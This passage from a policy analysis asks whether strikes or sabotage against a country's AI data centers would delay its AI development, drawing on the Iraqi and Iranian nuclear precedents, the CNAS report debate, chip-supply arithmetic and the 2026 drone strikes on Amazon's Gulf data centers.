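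Mueller also points out that a state can't make itself as hard to attack as possible while staying vulnerable to reassure its rival. MAIM requires it to stay vulnerable. After an attack, the governments that continued their nuclear programs made them harder to attack. Iraq built a second enrichment plant as a copy of the first, and Iran moved workshops into tunnels. If AI powers behave similarly, an agreement not to fortify data centers would probably not survive the first serious attack, when MAIM would most depend on it.

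### The dispute over the CNAS report

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the argument to a wider public in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how that would affect competition between the United States and China. He doesn't predict when AGI will arrive.

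Press coverage focused on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to prepare for attacks on Chinese data centers. The report does discuss such attacks, and Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French technology site Developpez.com quotes that passage in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Stokes also writes that a state that is behind could try to sabotage the leading state's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

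The CNAS report makes nine headline recommendations, none of which calls for bombing. The one relevant to attacks is to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first. The report also recommends talks with China and with allies.

Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centers because of how China might use them would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. Both remarks appear in 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a hostile article on a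 Chinese-language site in Canada. The article adds that a think tank's report is not government policy.

The headlines overstated what Stokes recommends, but Hartung's objection still applies to what Stokes said. Deciding what evidence would justify a strike is more than a thought experiment. It is also sensible to do before a crisis, because outsiders understood the Iraqi and Iranian programs so poorly.

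The report's summary and recommendations don't mention Osirak, Stuxnet or the strikes on Iran, and they give no recovery time. Stokes compared AI with nuclear weapons at the event, but to make the point that officials once had to learn the science before they could make policy. An exercise on when and how to intervene would be more useful if it continued for several simulated years after the attack, because much of what determined whether attacks on Iraq and Iran were worthwhile happened in the years that followed. Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. If he is right, the United States would have more time to respond in other ways and less reason to choose the most dangerous one.

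Accepted limits on such attacks may already be weakening. Delaney describes missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside current norms. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that, according to analysts, the United States and Iran had both attacked data centers in the Gulf region during their war. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had reportedly also threatened the Stargate AI data center in the United Arab Emirates. The war had begun for other reasons, and one of the data centers attacked handled bank payments. The attacks make data centers more ordinary military targets, but they are not a precedent for starting a war to stop a rival's AI.

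### Would an attack drive AI development into hiding?

Several of these writers expect an attacked country to continue developing AI less visibly. Delaney thinks the United States might move training to hardened underground data centers or spread it over many sites, and that its government would probably take a more active role. Wildeford and Delaney mention concealed data centers and military AI projects in protected places. Together, these writers predict that an attack would replace open, commercial development with a secret effort led by the state.

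Iraq is the obvious precedent, since it was planning to enrich uranium in secret within months of the 1981 raid. Iran responded less dramatically to sabotage, but it did move work to better-protected places and give inspectors less access.

These cases are a weaker precedent for AI than they seem, because the nuclear programs already belonged to governments. The cases can show that a state will hide its own program after an attack, but not that it will take over an industry run by private companies. Iraq's leader also wanted a bomb before the raid. An American president who had shown little interest in superintelligence might react to an attack by taking control of the companies or by accepting a treaty, and nothing in Iraq's history helps predict which.

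Not every attack led to a hidden program. Syria apparently never tried to replace its reactor, Iraq did not restart its program after 1991, and nobody has publicly confirmed Israel's claim that Iran resumed secret weapons work after June 2025.

Hiding also slows a program down, which critics of attacks sometimes leave out. Iraq's secret route was slower than buying a finished reactor, and after almost ten years it had produced only a tiny fraction of the uranium it needed. A secret AI project might likewise lose time building underground, splitting up its computing and recruiting people who wouldn't be able to publish. An attack could therefore push a rival into hiding and still delay it. The attacker would gain some months or years but know much less about the rival's progress.

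Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. The planners of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq also had satellites, but they missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. A large data center is probably harder to miss because it needs so much power and cooling, but an image of the building won't show what the chips inside are being used to train.

Some of the shift toward state control might happen without any attack. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a US congressional commission's proposal for a government-backed "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. If the US or Chinese government would have taken control within a few years anyway, an attack would only bring that forward, much as the Osirak raid probably brought forward Iraq's enrichment program.

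## Where does the comparison with an AI program hold, and where does it fail?

If an attacker destroyed a large share of a country's AI data centers but could not stop new chips from arriving, the country could probably regain its lost computing power within a year. Iran has not recovered that fast from the strikes of June 2025. If the attacker could also stop the chips, the country might be worse off than Iran was after Stuxnet, because Iran could make its own centrifuges, while very few countries can make advanced AI chips. The nuclear cases are also a poor guide to how much civilian computing a government could take over after an attack, and to how a target with nuclear weapons would respond.

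### Part by part

| Nuclear program | AI program | Effect on recovery | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| centrifuges | AI chips | faster, if deliveries continue | factories make them in far larger numbers |
| enrichment halls | data centers and their power supply | faster, unless power runs short | many sites, with more under construction |
| enriched uranium | trained models | slower | an old model saves little of the work on the next one |
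| sanctioned imports | chip supply | slower, if exporters cut it off | smugglers can't easily replace millions of chips |
| inspections | monitoring of compute | faster | nobody can enter the sites and stop the work |

Centrifuges and AI chips are both standard machines that work in large groups, so a program that loses some can carry on with the rest. But AI chips are far more numerous. Iran had just over 20,000 centrifuges before June 2025, while the research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 alone. AI developers would also tend to replace lost chips with better ones, whereas after Stuxnet Iran replaced broken IR-1 centrifuges with the same model.

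Chips should also survive some attacks that ruin centrifuges. When the power failed at Natanz in April 2021, many of the spinning centrifuges probably crashed. A chip that loses power just stops, and developers can resume training a model from the last saved copy.

Iran enriched uranium at three declared plants, but AI computing power (compute) is spread much more widely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, or about half a percent each on average. Around 72 percent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An attacker would therefore probably have to hit dozens of sites to destroy half of the American total. A single company can be much more exposed. At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's xAI got most of its compute from two data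 centers in Memphis, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The largest new data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. A country could try to save time by putting its new chips in older data centers, but *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that these may lack the electrical supply and liquid cooling that current AI hardware needs. In the paper's model of national AI capacity, chips, electricity, water and skilled staff all take different lengths of time to expand, and growth stalls when any of them runs short. A country could therefore have replacement chips but no power to run them. Building underground, as Iran did, would take longer. If it took three to five times as long, as the MAIM proposal suggests, a large site might need six years or more.

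Enriched uranium and trained models both store work that a program has already done. Developers can copy a model to other sites at almost no cost, so an attacker would find it very hard to destroy every copy. But a surviving model saves less of the work needed for the next step. Iran's surviving uranium already contained about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has limited data after early 2025. At that pace, last year's model took only 20 to 25 percent as much compute as this year's will, and developers can't reuse most of that compute. They can use the old model to write code or produce training data for its successor, but they still need chips to train the successor.

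AI researchers don't have to work where the chips are, so they would probably survive an attack on data centers, just as nearly all of Iraq's nuclear staff survived the 1981 raid.

Chip supply is the part of an AI program that an attacker could most easily turn into a lasting obstacle. Iran had to smuggle in special steel but built its own centrifuges, whereas AI developers mostly buy finished chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's compute. Chip factories can't simply double their output for a customer that has lost a data center. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors. A country that needed extra chips would have to take them from other buyers.

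China would find that harder than the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research that found China more exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) identifies lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, as the critical constraint on making AI chips entirely in China. China would still have some AI chips, because the Chinese company Huawei makes them. But Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest.

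Chip smuggling resembles Iran's experience more closely. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 per H100, the price Epoch uses, $3 billion would buy about 120,000 chips. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Smuggling could sustain a nuclear program that needed several thousand centrifuges, but it would replace a large loss of AI chips very slowly.

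No international agency counts AI chips the way the IAEA counted centrifuges at Natanz. Outsiders can spot large data centers from satellite images and building permits, but Epoch's map leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many of these systems are available remotely through cloud services, so finding a building doesn't show who is using it. A developer that lost its data centers could rent computing abroad without any construction that would show up in satellite images.

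That makes recovery quicker and harder to track. Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 had the authority to enter nuclear sites and shut them down. Nobody has that authority over an AI program, and an attacker would probably have to win a war to get it.

### How long would lost chips take to replace?

The growth of the chip industry gives a rough answer. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown at almost the same rate. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares growth in the capacity to run AI agents with growth in raw computing capacity, which Epoch estimates grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

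Suppose a country's stock of compute also grows 2.5 times a year. Call its size on the day of the attack 1, and let *f* be the share that the attacker destroys. Without the attack, the stock after *t* years would be 2.5^t, so new deliveries would have added 2.5^t − 1. If those deliveries arrive on schedule despite the attack, the country has the surviving 1 − *f* plus the deliveries, or 2.5^t − *f*. It is back to its old size when 2.5^t equals 1 + *f*:

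time to regain the old size = ln(1 + f) / ln(2.5) years

A country that loses half its compute regains its previous total in about five months, and one that loses all of it takes nine months. Neither has to order extra chips, because it was already going to buy enough to replace the ones it lost.

Growth could instead depend on what is left. AI companies buy chips partly with the revenue that their existing chips bring in, so a company that loses half its compute might afford only half as many new ones. The stock after *t* years is then (1 − *f*) × 2.5^t, and the formula changes:

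time to regain the old size = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(2.5) years

Losing half now costs nine months, and losing 90 percent costs two and a half years.

The time a country takes to regain its old stock measures repair rather than setback. The table therefore also shows how much the attack delays the country in reaching 2.5 times that stock, the level it would have reached after one year without the attack.

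| Share destroyed | Old size regained, deliveries continue | Delay in reaching 2.5 times the old size, deliveries continue | Either one, if growth depends on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 month | half a month | 1 month |
| 50 percent | 5 months | 2 months | 9 months |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 4 months | 30 months |
| 100 percent | 9 months | 4 months | never |

If chip deliveries continue, the setback is smaller for larger goals, because the lost chips are a smaller share of what the country needs. But if growth depends on what is left, the setback is the same for every later goal. The country's ability to pay could therefore matter more than the physical damage. A government that considered AI vital to national security would probably cover much of the cost, which makes the shorter delays more plausible for a rich country. Private investors might be less willing to fund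 new data centers that could also be bombed.

Neither formula works if the attacker or its allies can cut off the supply of chips. The country then has only its surviving chips and whatever it can make or smuggle, and its AI program may never regain its old size.

The growth rate of 2.5 times a year is also a worldwide figure. A country could recover faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, or more slowly if sellers preferred safer customers. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that it has already fallen from roughly sixfold in 2023, and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, a country that lost half its compute would need a year to regain it, even if deliveries stayed on schedule.

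Buildings and power could run short before chips do. The country could install the chips already scheduled for delivery only if the attacker spared the data centers under construction and the power lines serving them. Any extra chips bought to catch up would need extra buildings, which could take up to two years to build. Installation adds less time than it used to. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put delivered hardware to use in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

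Regaining its old size also doesn't bring a country level with a rival that kept growing. Suppose two countries start with equal compute and one loses half. If its deliveries continue, it is back to its old size in five months, but its rival then has 1.5 times as much. It has 80 percent of its rival's compute after a year and 92 percent after two. If its growth instead depends on the compute it has left, it stays at 50 percent of its rival's.

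Delay matters differently in AI than in the nuclear cases. If Iran built a bomb a year late, it would still have a bomb. For an AI program, a few months at half strength could decide the outcome if the race were nearly over, but would matter much less if the race had many years to run.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran has provided a small test of how data centers recover from an attack. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign, objects struck an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and the fire department cut the power. 404 Media reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, expected to need "several hours" to restore the connection.

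Drones hit two Amazon sites in the Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. By 3 March Amazon was warning of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply (Fortune, 2026). Water from the firefighting did further damage. Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*.

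In April Amazon said that neither region could support customers' applications and that it had stopped billing for both. Tanna reported for Reuters that the company expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on restoring the data and services held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is one or more data centers kept separate from other zones so that a single failure won't stop the whole region.

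*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it is working on replacing the damaged infrastructure and will give an update "in the coming months". Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* noted that the company had given no date for recovery. Some headlines made the closure sound permanent, and Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) described the sites as impossible to restart.

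Amazon first forecast that recovery would take hours, then months, and then gave no date. Its first estimate was far too low, even though it owned the buildings and could send in its own engineers. This is a good reason to distrust an attacker's early estimates of the damage to a rival's data centers, which the attacker can see only from above. However, Amazon made its first estimate while the fire department still controlled the site, and more attacks followed.

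The strikes also defeated cloud companies' usual precaution, which is to spread services over several zones on the assumption that only one will fail at a time. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard backup arrangements failed because several sites were physically damaged at once. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), Amazon said that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Iraq also relied on duplication when it planned a second enrichment plant. Backups work against an attacker only if they are too far apart, or too well hidden, for one campaign to reach them all.

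Amazon said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, though it had an obvious interest in stressing this and did not say how long it took. The sites were still out of use after six months, but much of their work had moved elsewhere. As in the nuclear cases, restoring the work and rebuilding the sites took different amounts of time. Customers who kept their data only in the damaged zones lost it, and AI developers would face the same risk with any model they had not copied to another region.

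These outages are weaker evidence about how quickly anyone could rebuild a data center. Amazon was working in a war zone, and Iran was still firing drones and missiles at American bases in the region in early September. Like Iran at Natanz, Amazon had good reason not to put expensive equipment back in a place an enemy had just hit. It also planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 and had plenty of other places to invest it. A country whose main AI data centers had been destroyed would be in much more of a hurry to rebuild.

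We also can't learn much from the strikes about an attack on a major AI program. They hit a few commercial sites in two small countries, and customers could move because Amazon had working data centers elsewhere. If an attacker destroyed a third of a large country's compute, far more users would have to compete for the machines that were left. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is.

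There are early signs that data centers may follow nuclear plants underground. Tom's Hardware reported that by September the Emirates was considering underground data centers. Iran had moved its centrifuge workshops underground, but it took only a few attacks for the Emirates to consider a similar move, even though it was not the main target.

### Computing that a government could take over

OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran cloud services or the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. In an emergency, a government could order companies to hand some of that capacity to an AI developer that had lost its own.

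Epoch estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, and that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used slightly less than half of them. The other 2 million or more were doing other work, and they exceeded the total OpenAI was using. So if an attacker had destroyed all of OpenAI's data centers that winter, the US government could in principle have replaced the lost computing capacity from Google alone.

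Iraq and Iran had no reserve comparable to the spare AI chips, which are already running in data centers with power and cooling. The closest parallel is the stored centrifuges that Iran used to repair Natanz in 2021, but those had been sitting idle.

In practice, the switch would be slower than the arithmetic suggests, because much of Google's compute runs on chips Google designed, and OpenAI's engineers would have to adapt their software. They might also have to spread a training run over many sites. But AI companies have already given one another access to large amounts of compute without any emergency. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

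Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A government that took over cloud capacity would therefore be taking it from hospitals, banks and other paying customers. It would probably be willing to do this after a foreign attack, at least for a while, but might not be for a project that the public did not support.

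This reserve may also shrink. In a simple illustration from Epoch, the two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80 percent within five years. Losses from an attack on their data centers would then be much harder to replace from civilian sources. China already has less to fall back on, since only about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 has gone there.

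Hitting the laboratories' own data centers may therefore not be enough to cause a long delay. An attacker would also have to destroy much of the computing that the rest of the economy relies on, and the target's government would have trouble seeing that as a limited strike against one dangerous project.

### A target that can hit back

None of the countries whose nuclear programs were attacked had nuclear weapons at the time. Iraq did not seriously retaliate in 1981, and neither did Syria in 2007. Iran has fired on American bases and damaged commercial data centers, but the United States and China could do far more damage to each other, so an attack on either one's AI program might lead to serious retaliation.

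Retaliation could cancel the attacker's gain even if neither side used nuclear weapons. If two equal rivals each destroyed half of the other's compute, normal deliveries would restore both to their old size in five months, and neither would be ahead. The attacker would still have gained if it only wanted to slow AI development everywhere, but if it wanted to catch up, it would have risked a nuclear war without achieving that. A country far behind has less compute to lose, so it could still see the exchange as worthwhile.

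Fear of retaliation would also limit what an attacker dared to do. No country could safely bomb a nuclear power repeatedly, as Israel and the United States have bombed Iran. An attacker would more likely choose sabotage it could deny, so Stuxnet is probably a better guide to the damage than the June 2025 strikes.

An AI program could not assume that chips would keep arriving during an open war. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the most advanced chips, and fighting near either place could stop deliveries to the attacker as well as the target. More distant fighting can also threaten supply, as when the war with Iran blocked exports of liquid helium from Qatar, which supplies about 38 percent of the world total. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) warned in April that the shortage threatened chipmaking, which needs helium for cooling.

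The damage to chip supplies seems limited so far. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But losing some of the world's helium is a much smaller shock than losing Taiwan's factories. The recovery times of five to nine months therefore fit a limited attack much better than a war between the United States and China, in which both countries might have to manage for years with the chips they had left.
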